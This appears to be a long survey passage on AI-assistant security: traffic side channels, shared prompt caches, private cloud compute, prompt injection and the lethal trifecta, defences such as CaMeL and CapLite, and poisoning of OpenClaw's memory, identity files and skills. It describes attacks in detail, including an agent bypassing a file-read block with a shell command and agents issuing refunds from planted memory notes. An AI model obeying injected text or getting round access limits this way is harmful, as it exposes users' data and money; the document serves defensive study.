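1. The model writes its reply one token at a time, and the service sends each token as soon as it is ready, so that the user can start reading.
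2. The server encrypts each piece separately. Encryption hides the letters but not how many there are, because the encrypted piece is the same length as the original plus a fixed amount.
3. Someone on the route, such as an internet provider, a government or a person on the same Wi-Fi network, records the size and arrival time of each packet.
4. The eavesdropper has already asked the same service many questions, some on the topic of interest and some not, and has trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of traffic apart.
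5. The classifier estimates whether the recorded conversation was on the topic.

If each word is one token, a reply that begins "Money laundering is illegal" produces tokens of 5, 11, 3 and 8 characters, counting the spaces. Many other sentences fit those four lengths, but far fewer texts fit a sequence of several hundred.

In 2024 Roy Weiss and colleagues used such lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's replies and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Providers responded with padding, which adds random filler to each piece, and batching, which sends several tokens together. *SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that these measures made the original attack ineffective.

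Identifying a prompt's topic is easier than recovering its words. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested topic identification on 28 hosted models. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, then sent each version 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They kept 20 of the versions out of the classifier's training data to test whether it could recognise new wordings.

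A classifier that caught every money-laundering conversation with no false alarms would score 100%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Packet sizes were usually enough, and timing added little for most models.

A real eavesdropper would have to find a few conversations among many, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a set in which one conversation in 10,000 was on the target topic. For the same 17 models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could identify a fifth of the target conversations without flagging any others.

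That estimate is weaker than it sounds. When the eavesdropper tries to catch half of the target conversations instead, the projected share of correct flags for several models drops from 100% straight to 10.5%. A single false alarm among about 2,300 test conversations would produce exactly this drop:

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10,000/2,343) ≈ 0.105

"No false alarms" therefore appears to mean none in a test of roughly that size. A classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000 would usually raise no false alarms in such a test. But if it caught a fifth of the targets in the projected crowd, five out of six of its flags would be wrong. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading. The attack is more plausible against one person the eavesdropper already suspects, because a few false alarms matter less in that case.

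All these results predate the providers' fixes, which OpenAI and xAI introduced in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Padding lowered the attack's score for GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's servers only from 97.5% to 92.9%, yet Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) concludes that the attack is no longer a practical risk there. This is reasonable for mass surveillance, because the attack had a similar score, 90.1%, for GPT-4o without padding on the same servers, and about 99% of the flags for that model in the projection were wrong. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* found no indication that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

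### Why the fixes don't reach every app

Many people use a hosted model through another company's app, which passes their prompts to the provider and returns the replies. The provider can pad its replies to the app, but if the app forwards them one token at a time, an eavesdropper near the user can see the pattern that the padding was meant to hide.

*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found this weakness in many ordinary deployments. The web chatbots for GPT, Claude and Gemini used both padding and batching. Most other services did not, partly because the standard software for building chatbots did not support padding. The researchers collected thousands of conversations on ten medical and ten legal topics, then trained classifiers to recognise the topics from traffic.

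| Service tested | Medical topics identified | Legal topics identified |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| Third-party chatbot using GPT | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o through the API | 73.0% | 80.7% |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The conditions favoured the attacker, since every conversation was on one of ten known topics and the prompts had a regular structure. Zhang and colleagues also tried to reconstruct whole conversations and report an average success rate of 95%, but they counted a reconstruction as a success if it was at least 50% similar in meaning to the original.

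Agents' network traffic may also reveal what kind of task they are doing, because each kind produces its own pattern of model calls. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded the traffic of teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts, and identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. They ran open-weight models on their own server, so the result doesn't show whether the big providers' padding hides the pattern.

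A user can remove most of this information by turning off streaming, where the service allows it, so that the reply arrives in one piece. An offline local model avoids the problem because it sends no reply over a network.

### Shared prompt caches

Another customer of the same provider may be able to test guesses about a user's prompts without seeing any of the user's traffic. Hosted services also cache calculations for the beginnings of recent prompts, and strangers share that cache, so the timing attack that LLAnalyzer demonstrated on a local server can work there too.

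*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether two accounts share a prompt cache. One account sends a long prompt of random letters. A second account then sends a prompt that starts with the same letters and measures how long the first token takes to arrive. Because nobody else would have sent those letters, an unusually fast response means that the two accounts share a cache. The researchers repeated this 250 times and compared the times with those for 250 entirely new prompts.

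In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of 17 providers, 7 of which shared the cache between all customers for some models. OpenAI was one of the seven. It shared the cache for a model that converts text into numbers for searching, but not for its chat model. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported the problem.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks and found no cache sharing between customers who connected directly. But all three shared caches between customers who connected through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers through one account. OpenRouter normally sends everyone's requests under its own credentials, so each provider treats all OpenRouter users as a single customer. On Groq, every test prompt from one OpenRouter user produced a cache match for another, compared with 4.8% on OpenAI.

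The sharing stopped when users supplied their own keys for the providers. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025. The company acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after he gave it access.

Both studies used made-up prompts, so they show that the caches leaked but not that anyone stole a real prompt. As on a local server, an attacker has to guess how the text begins, so an app's fixed system prompt is an easier target than a personal letter.

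### Private cloud computing

Retention rules, court orders and bankruptcies matter because the provider receives prompts that it can read and could keep. Private cloud computing is meant to change that, and it is hosted services' best answer to the case for local models. The main examples, Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute, send requests that are too demanding for a phone to servers designed to shut out even the company's own staff.

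The first part of the design is attestation, a way for a server to prove what software it is running. When the server starts, its hardware computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key built into the machine. The user's device checks the signature and the fingerprint before it sends anything, then encrypts the request so that only a server that passed the check can read it.

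The software on that server is stateless, meaning it uses the request to produce an answer and then discards both. If this works, there are no old chats for a court to order preserved or for a bankrupt company to sell.

But a fingerprint is useful only if outsiders know what software it belongs to. Apple therefore publishes its server software so that researchers can inspect it, and its devices will not use a server running anything else. Google has published a description of its system, and Chung and Badhe note that the security company NCC Group has done a limited review of it. Chung and Badhe give more weight to a completed study of a system than to the system being open to study.

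Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is free of mistakes, because a version with a serious flaw also has a valid fingerprint. The proof also depends on the hardware keeping its signing key secret. Anyone who extracted that key from a chip could impersonate a trustworthy server.

As Chung and Badhe point out, proof that a system is isolated, such as attestation, does not establish that it uses data appropriately for the task. In the work meeting example, an attested server could process the email about medical leave exactly as promised, delete it, and still return a follow-up message that mentions the leave.

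They also warn against applying a result for one component to the whole product. An assistant might send some requests to an attested server and others to an ordinary one, or pass the answer to an online tool that keeps its own logs. A stateless server cannot remember the user, so any persistent memory must be stored and protected elsewhere.

### What a provider can do that a home user can't

A large provider employs people to look for attacks. TechRadar quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring detected some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic then kept the affected services offline until their suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws. Few home users would notice an intruder on their computer.

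Providers can also fix a flaw for all their users at once. When OpenAI added padding to its replies, users didn't have to install anything. But the fix for Ollama's memory flaw protects only the people who install it, and the owner of a forgotten server may never hear about it.

Users of a hosted service have to wait for the provider to fix a vulnerability. McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers about Whisper Leak in June 2025. By November, several had declined to fix it, and others had not replied despite repeated attempts to reach them.

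## How do web access and tools expose an assistant to attack?

Web access brings in text from strangers, any of which may contain a prompt injection, and gives the assistant a way to send data out. Email, shared documents and many other tools also do both.

Even opening a web page sends information, because the harness has to request an address, and the address can contain data. A hidden instruction could make the model add the date of the user's hospital appointment to an address on the attacker's site, and the attacker could then read the date in the site's log. An image in the model's reply can leak data the same way, because the chat application has to request the image's address to display it.

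Anthropic designed Claude's web tool to open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, so that the model could not build an address out of private data. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes how Ayush Paul got around this rule in 2026. But the tool also followed links on pages it had already opened. Paul's site told AI assistants to identify their user and offered a link for each letter of the alphabet. By following one link after another, Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer in the site's records. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

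### Testing the lethal trifecta

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data from an assistant that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The post lists 17 cases from a period of about two years, in products that include ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the assistant's way to send data out, but nobody does this for users who combine tools from several makers themselves. Even a single add-on can provide all three elements. One for the code-hosting site GitHub could read public comments from anyone, access private projects and publish proposed changes.

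If Willison is right, removing any one element should stop the theft. The table applies this to an assistant that summarises email and drafts replies.

| Element removed | How | What stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | The assistant has no access to the mail account or saved logins | Theft of mail and files | False answers; damage to anything the assistant can change |
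| Untrusted content | The assistant reads mail only from people the user trusts | Attacks by strangers | Attacks from a trusted person's hacked account, or in text that person forwards |
| Outbound channel | The assistant can save drafts but cannot send them or contact outside addresses | Direct transfer of data to the attacker | False summaries; deleted or altered files; a draft that the user sends without checking |

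For most people, the outbound channel is the easiest part of the trifecta to give up, because an email assistant needs access to email and few users could vet every sender. The trifecta is a good test for data theft, but an assistant that passes it can still do harm. A malicious email could add a false claim to the assistant's summary that the landlord has a new bank account, and the user could then pay the attacker even though no data left the computer. An assistant with permission to delete mail could also destroy it without sending anything.

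The wording of the user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted tasks by how much the user had specified. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the content determine the action, as in "do whatever this email asks". The assistant is then supposed to follow instructions in the email, so an attacker's instruction looks much like the ones the user wanted it to follow.

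### A hosted agent and a local autocomplete tool

In June 2026 the browser maker Brave published attacks on Cotypist and Mozilla's Tabstack. Tabstack is a hosted service that browses the web for other software. Cotypist suggests the next words as someone types on a Mac, using a model that runs on the same machine. The table summarises the results in Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*.

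| | Tabstack | Cotypist |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs on | Remote servers | User's Mac |
| Entry point | Invisible text on a web page | Text in a local document |
| Result | The agent sent the conversation history to the attacker through a web form | The tool suggested wrong words and the user's credentials |
| Human involvement | None after the request to summarise the page | The user must press a key to accept each suggestion |
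| Response | Mozilla confirmed the flaw in a day and fixed it within three weeks | The Cotypist team confirmed the flaw in a day; Brave lists no fix |

Brave competes with Mozilla, but both companies confirmed that Brave's account was accurate. Brave concludes that the risk of injection does not depend on where the model runs. The two cases support this, because in both products untrusted text entered the same context window as trusted instructions.

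Comparing Tabstack with Cotypist can't show whether local or networked models are safer, because the products differ in almost every other way. Tabstack could browse and submit forms without asking, and a local model with those tools could have caused the same leak. Cotypist had no tools, so a password it suggested would reach other people only if the user accepted the suggestion and then sent or published the text. Those steps are a safeguard, although people who type quickly may accept a suggestion before reading it.

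### How an application for local models leaked data

Ollama's desktop application gives a more direct test of local models, because running them is its main purpose. PromptArmor's *Unpatched Ollama Vulnerabilities* describes an attack on it. PromptArmor is a security company that looks for flaws in AI products. The attack works like this:

1. The user asks Ollama about a web page or a file from someone else.
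2. The page or file contains instructions in tiny white text on a white background.
3. The model follows them and includes HTML, the code that web pages are made of, in its answer.
4. The application runs this code instead of showing it as text. A fake login page covers the whole window, and it is still there after the user restarts the program.
5. The user types in a password, which goes to the attacker.

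Other versions of the attack sent out text from documents the user had uploaded. They sent it through a request from the web search tool, an image URL, or other HTML. None of these attacks needed the user's approval.

The model's location made no difference to the leak. The model only produced text, which the application then turned into a request to the attacker's server. The application would have done the same with identical text from a hosted model. PromptArmor's *Local models do not stop data exfiltration* therefore recommends fixing the application. The application could show answers as plain text, remove dangerous code from them, or block its window from loading anything from outside addresses.

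This fits with the tests in which Ibrahim and colleagues saw no prompts leave the machine. Ollama sent nothing out by itself, but an attacker could make it do so. Turning off web search may therefore not be enough to make an assistant offline. If the application can load images and the computer has an internet connection, an attacker may need only one malicious file to send data out.

PromptArmor reported the flaws to Ollama in December 2025 and published them in May 2026, after Ollama had not replied to the report or several reminders.

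PromptArmor also lists 20 flaws it found in AI products, most of them hosted. None of the flaws depended on where the model ran. The company sells monitoring for such flaws and chose the 20 itself, so they are not a fair sample, but they give an idea of what tends to go wrong. Nine involved the way an application displayed the model's output, and ten involved a weak or faulty approval step (one product had both problems).

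### Least privilege and blocked traffic

Least privilege, a common principle in computer security, means giving a program only the access its task requires. An assistant that summarises unread email and drafts replies needs to read messages and save drafts, but not to send or delete mail or open web pages.

Limits on an assistant's access to data have to cover every route to that data. Google's coding tool Antigravity refused to open a file of secret keys with its ordinary file reader. During an attack by PromptArmor, the model bypassed this block by running a system command that printed the file. Willison advises giving coding agents only keys for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a stolen key does little damage.

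Blocking outbound traffic removes one element of the trifecta. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI warns that injections can still appear in what ChatGPT reads and make its answers wrong. Willison welcomes the feature because it blocks requests using fixed rules, which an attacker cannot bypass by manipulating a model. He also notes the implication that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer the same protection.

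A less drastic method is an allow-list, a list of the only addresses an assistant may contact. Willison's posts describe three that failed:

- Antigravity's list included a public service where anyone can create an address and read the requests that arrive.
- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact Anthropic's own servers. PromptArmor's injection supplied an attacker's account key, and the agent uploaded the user's files to that account.
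- Salesforce's list included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers bought the domain and received customer data through it.

The people who wrote the lists had thought all of these addresses were safe. A better test for each entry is whether an outsider could read what the assistant sends there.

### The Rule of Two and human approval

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

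- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's outbound channel because it also covers actions such as deleting a file. Under Meta's rule, an agent must not work unsupervised if its task needs all three properties.

Meta applies this to an email assistant. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders (leaving B and C), keep it away from real data (leaving A and C), or require a person to approve each message to an unknown recipient (leaving A and B). An agent can also change properties during a session, for example by searching the web first, then permanently losing its ability to communicate before it opens private files.

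In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe". An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage without seeing any private data. Meta accepted the objection and changed the wording. It now presents the rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and lists false answers among the harms that remain.

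The rule also relies on people to read what they approve. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid developers by replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Auto mode, a setting in which Anthropic's coding agent screens actions itself, would have blocked 89% of the commands. Anthropic was promoting auto mode when it published these figures, but human approval still looks like a weak last defence, at least when requests are frequent.

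### How CaMeL separates planning from data

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, tries to make an assistant safe even when it needs all three properties. It uses two models. A planner decides what to do and never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

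1. The planner receives only the user's request and writes a short program. The program fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email. The planner does not see it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns one item in a fixed format, an email address.
4. The interpreter records that this address came from the email, which is an untrusted source.
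5. Before it sends the reminder, the interpreter checks the address against a security policy. If the address belongs to a trusted contact, the message goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's password resets. The instruction may fool the quarantined model, but that model cannot forward anything, and the program has no forwarding step. The attacker could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's earlier two-model design had this flaw, which steps 4 and 5 are meant to address.

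CaMeL does not guarantee that answers are true. If the user asks for a summary of an email, the quarantined model writes it from whatever the email contains, including false bank details. Someone also has to write and maintain the security policies, and requiring approval too often brings back the problem of users who approve everything.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, chat, banking and travel accounts. In these tests, CaMeL stops nearly all attacks but also prevents assistants from finishing many ordinary tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL with 15 open-weight models. It let through 20 of 13,935 attacks, and the models completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4%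 without a defence.

Defences can also reduce the number of tasks that newer hosted models complete. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, began with 40 AgentDojo cases in which GPT-5.6-Luna completed every task and resisted every attack. They then rewrote the cases so that the injected instructions stayed close to the user's topic and applied only under a certain condition. Without a defence, seven of the 40 new attacks succeeded. With the CaMeL defence, one succeeded, but the model completed only 11 of the 40 tasks.

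CaMeL reduces the number of tasks completed partly because the planner has to write a working program. In Xu and colleagues' tests, one model failed to produce a usable program in 68% of runs. Gemma 4 12B failed in only about 3%, and its results were much better. Under attack, it completed 55.5% of tasks with CaMeL and 63.4% without, while the number of successful attacks fell from 357 to none with CaMeL. This supports the prediction in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that the loss in task completion will probably shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The GPT-5.6-Luna result is evidence against it, but comes from only 40 cases.

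CaMeL also fails some tasks because its planner must choose its steps before the data has been read, which better programming cannot change. It cannot plan for "Do whatever this email asks," for example, because the steps are in the email. In Ma and colleagues' tests, requests like this were also the most vulnerable to attack, so some of the tasks CaMeL fails are ones an assistant should perhaps not do unsupervised.

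CaMeL is also harder to apply to agents that use a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a long plan with branches for whatever might appear on the screen. Their system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. Injected text could not add steps to the plan, but an attacker could still mislead the model that read the screen. For example, an advert disguised as a cookie notice could get the agent to click through to a malicious site, because the plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices.

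A policy can check the recipient of an email, but a click is harder to check because its effect depends on what is under the pointer. Shell commands may pose a similar problem. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's approach to agents that use a shell and found no clear reduction in successful attacks, though the paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation.

### Filters and attackers who adapt

An alternative is to use filters, which scan incoming text and block or remove anything that looks like an injection. In Chang and colleagues' test, a filter based on a language model let through 3 of the 40 rewritten attacks, and the assistant completed 90% of its tasks. CaMeL let through one attack. That difference could easily be chance, but CaMeL completed less than a third as many tasks.

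The filter looks like the better choice on these numbers, but the attacks were not designed to defeat it, and a real attacker can keep rewriting an injection until it works.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. They used several automated methods and a competition with more than 500 people. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Three of the four filters tested had attack success rates over 90%, and the fourth, PIGuard, had a rate of 71%. The success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96%.

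One successful injection looked like a company policy note instructing staff to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain temporary file. A filter that blocked text like this would also block many genuine messages.

In Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks on filters, the attacker could see how confident the filter was in each decision, a big advantage that someone who sends a malicious email usually doesn't have. Ma and colleagues' AutoDojo is closer to real conditions, since its attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded. PIGuard had stopped all the standard attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but 28% of AutoDojo's adaptive attacks succeeded. An attacker can also download an open filter such as PIGuard and practise against a private copy, which makes Nasr and colleagues' stronger test more relevant to people who rely on such a filter at home.

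None of the 12 defences used an approach like CaMeL's. Defences that restrict actions have held up better so far. Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions, kept successful attacks rare in AutoDojo. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that attacks on an agent with a defence outside the model succeeded 4.2% of the time before the attacker adapted and 2.6% afterwards.

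The newest hosted agents may need less help resisting injection attacks. In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts against recent Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is a strong result, but the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and an attacker can try others. Willison gives the example of a project whose instructions tell the agent to install a malicious package before it runs the tests. An agent would have trouble telling this from an ordinary part of the job.

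### Which defences can a local model support?

Some of the best defences work equally well with any model, whether it has 4 billion parameters or a trillion. These include a firewall, read-only access to an account and an application that shows answers as plain text. Local users have to set these up themselves, whereas ChatGPT users can turn on Lockdown Mode.

*CourtGuard* (2025) builds a filter from models small enough to run on a home computer. Developers can also train small models to resist injections, as *LocalAlign* (2026) did with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The paper calls the loss of general ability small, but the 4-billion-parameter model's score on one demanding test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 56.7% to 49.4%. Such models still need limits on what they can do, because adaptive attacks defeated Meta SecAlign, which relies on the same kind of training.

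Defences that restrict actions are harder to run on small models, because many of them require the model to write its own restrictions. CaMeL requires it to write a program, Progent a list of permissions, and IPIGuard and DRIFT a plan of the allowed tool calls. Xu and colleagues tested these four defences and CapLite, a system they designed for small models, mostly on models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters.

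| Defence | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Ordinary tasks completed | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 35.7% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

Attacks got through when a model made mistakes in its permissions or plans. Mistakes in a CaMeL program usually made the task fail instead, which is safer. However, CaMeL used more than three times as many tokens as an undefended assistant, a serious drawback on slow home hardware.

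CapLite makes the model commit to a list of actions before it reads any outside text. Ordinary code, not the model, then decides whether each action is allowed, and blocks it unless the user's request states every important detail, such as the recipient or the amount. If a detail is missing, CapLite asks the user. Injected text therefore cannot add an action or redirect a payment, though the model can still plan badly.

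CapLite would still have to ask about the recipients for a request to draft replies to unread email, because the user has not named them. It also doesn't check the wording of a message or whether an answer is true. It completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended models, mostly because small models planned badly.

A local model could instead do only part of the work. Willison points out that CaMeL's quarantined model can be much weaker than its planner, so it could run on the user's computer while a hosted model does the planning. The provider would see the request to find Bob's address but not the email containing the address. The user would get a capable planner and keep much of the privacy of a local model.

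## What if the assistant runs locally but the model does not?

Many personal agents keep their harness, files and memory on the user's computer and rely on a hosted model for all the reading and planning. The provider then sees almost everything the model works with. An attacker who misleads the model may also be able to use the computer.

OpenClaw is the best-studied agent of this kind. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, and it was formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot. As Sims explains in *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) can manage your entire digital life*, people message it through WhatsApp, Telegram or another chat app as they would a human contact. It can read their email, change their files and browse the web.

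### The parts of OpenClaw

Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, divide the system into seven components. For tracing data, six parts matter most:

| Part | What it does | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Receives messages, keeps track of conversations and passes work to the tools | A program that runs all the time on the user's machine |
| Channels | Link the gateway to chat apps | The gateway and the chat companies' servers |
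| Memory file | Holds facts and preferences the agent has learned | User's machine |
| Identity files | Describe the agent's character, its rules and its owner | User's machine |
| Skills | Add abilities, through written instructions and sometimes program code | User's machine, often downloaded from a public registry called ClawHub |
| Model | Reads the context and chooses the next step | Usually a provider's servers |

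The agent can edit its own memory and identity files. This lets it adapt to its owner, which is much of OpenClaw's appeal, but one bad edit can affect every later conversation.

### What leaves the machine

Suppose the user is out and sends the email request from a phone, through Telegram:

1. Telegram's servers carry the request to the gateway at home.
2. The gateway adds the memory file, the identity files and the skills' written instructions, and sends everything to the model's provider. The provider receives the owner's profile whether or not the task needs it.
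3. The model asks for the unread messages. The gateway fetches them from the mail service with a key stored on the machine. The provider doesn't need this key.
4. The gateway sends the text of the messages to the provider.
5. The model writes the summary and the drafts. The gateway saves the drafts in the mail account and sends the summary back through Telegram, whose servers now handle a digest of the user's mail.
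6. The gateway saves the conversation on disk and may update the memory file. Nothing leaves the machine at this step, but the provider gets the new memory at the start of the next session.

OpenClaw stores data on the user's machine, but the remote model's provider can read whatever the agent sends to the model. Files that the agent never opens stay on the machine.

Other people's messages can reach the provider too. According to OpenClaw's security documentation, the owner decides who can give the agent commands, but by default the model also sees quoted messages and earlier parts of a thread from people who aren't allowed to give commands. In a group chat, messages from someone who has never used OpenClaw could be sent to an AI company, and those messages could also contain a prompt injection.

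Some variants of OpenClaw also send data through another company. QClaw, Tencent's version, runs on the user's computer, but commands from WeChat pass through a Tencent gateway first. KimiClaw connects the website of the Chinese company Moonshot AI to an OpenClaw agent running at home or in the cloud, and can upload local files to Moonshot's servers.

### What an attacker can reach

OpenClaw's default settings let the agent run commands without asking for approval. The documentation describes this as a deliberate choice for a single trusted user. The sandbox, which limits what a command can access, is optional. With these settings, a successful prompt injection can reach any file or program that OpenClaw's user account can.

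A fully hosted assistant exposes its user's chats and connected accounts to the provider, but a successful injection doesn't normally give the attacker access to the user's hard disk. OpenClaw with a hosted model and default settings exposes the user's data to the provider, and a successful injection can also give the attacker access to the disk. It usually has all the elements of the lethal trifecta as well.

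A local assistant that uses a remote model also has the storage problems of other local software. OpenClaw saves conversations as ordinary files, which are more revealing than the prompts LM Studio wrote to its log because they can include the emails and documents the agent fetched.

Owners can tighten all of these settings. The documentation recommends starting with a configuration in which the gateway accepts connections only from the same machine and the agent cannot run commands or use the file tools, then adding tools as needed. This agent can do much less, which is presumably why the defaults are different.

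### Poisoned memory and identity files

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after an attacker changes the files that OpenClaw relies on. They ran the assistant on a Mac Mini with a working Gmail account, local files and the payment service Stripe in test mode. They chose 12 harmful outcomes, such as emailing the owner's passport scan to an attacker, refunding all recent customers and deleting the agent's own files.

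The researchers tested four hosted models on 88 cases each, 76 with poisoning and 12 without, and averaged the results over five runs. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

Most attacks had two phases. In the first, the researchers tried to get a false entry into a file, such as a note that the owner regularly refunds customers in batches. In the second, they opened a new session and made an ordinary-sounding request for "the usual refund pass". The agent asked before refunding anyone when the note was absent, but when it was present, the agent treated the refunds as routine and issued them.

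Without poisoning, the harmful action happened in 24.6% of cases on average. This rose to 74.4% with false memories, 64.3% with altered identity files and 68.3% with malicious skills. The table reports the phases separately. The researchers made sure the planted material was already in place for the second phase, so earlier refusals don't lower the second-phase figures.

| Planted material | Phase | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
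|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory file | Agent accepted it | 100% | 98.3% | 100% | 75.0% |
| Memory file | Harm followed | 98.3% | 100% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Identity files | Agent accepted it | 89.2% | 85.4% | 96.2% | 65.4% |
| Identity files | Harm followed | 93.1% | 91.5% | 76.2% | 60.8% |
| Skill with malicious text | Harm followed | 75.0% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 3.3% |
| Skill with malicious code | Harm followed | 100% | 98.6% | 77.1% | 100% |

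Three of the models accepted almost every change to the memory file. Opus 4.6 accepted fewer, but it acted on false information in 80% of cases when that information was in the memory file, compared with 40% when it came up earlier in the same conversation.

The first-phase figures probably overstate what a stranger could do. The researchers sent their prompts through Telegram, the channel the owner would use, and asked the agent to record the false entry. A stranger would have the harder task of getting that request into an email or web page and having the model obey it. The second-phase figures are better evidence because they don't depend on how the entry got into the file, though the owner must still make a later request that sets off the harm.

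### Why skills with code almost always worked

A skill's written instructions go into the context window, where the model can notice if something is wrong. But when the model uses the skill, the computer runs the skill's code directly, and the model doesn't have to read it first.

One of the test skills looked up the user's IP address. Its instructions and the request that triggered it were harmless, but its code returned the correct address and deleted the agent's files in the background. Nothing in the model's input gave grounds for refusing.

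Opus 4.6 followed malicious text in only 3.3% of cases but ran malicious code in every case, because better judgement helps only with what the model reads. GPT-5.4 did somewhat better on code because it sometimes read the script first and refused to run it.

The table has no acceptance rate for skills because installing a skill is enough to plant it. In practice, the attacker has to persuade the owner to install the skill, much as with any other malicious program, so OpenClaw's documentation advises treating skill folders as trusted code.

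### Defences against poisoned files

Wang, Tu and colleagues tried several defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest attack success rates. The best was a security skill with a checklist to go through before any serious action. It cut the success rate of attacks through memory to 17.5% and through identity files to 9.2%, but attacks through skills still succeeded 63.8% of the time. The skill also had to be loaded at the start of each session. When the researchers only installed it, the agent didn't use it on its own, and attacks through memory succeeded 71.7% of the time.

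Wang, Tu and colleagues also told all four models to propose any lasting change to the memory and identity files and wait for the owner's approval. The share of malicious changes that reached the files fell from 87.0% to 5.0%, but the share of legitimate changes that did so also fell, from 100% to 13.2% or less, depending on the model. They conclude that this protection effectively stops the agent from learning.

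That seems too strong. The agent had instructions to wait for approval, so some of the "blocked" changes may just have been waiting for it. An owner could still approve the good ones, though the experiment doesn't show whether owners would spot the bad ones.

### Reading and changing the agent's memory

An attacker may want to read the agent's memory as well as change it. In *From Assistant to Double Agent*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested both attacks on OpenClaw with three older models, two of which (Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 7B) are open-weight.

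The researchers placed identifiable markers in the agent's memory. In 40 cases, an attacker tried to extract a marker from long-term memory, and in another 40, the attacker tried to replace one. The researchers checked OpenClaw's files to see whether each replacement had worked. In a separate test, they hid instructions in one tool's result to make the agent call a particular skill next. This test used 131 skills from OpenClaw's public registry that an attacker could misuse to cause harm, such as skills for sending email or moving money.

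The defences were all prompt-level, meaning they changed only the text the model reads. The table shows the most effective defence in each test. This was a set of instructions forbidding certain harmful actions in the memory test, and a "sandwich" of protective text around the prompt in the hidden-instructions test.

| Attack | Defence | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
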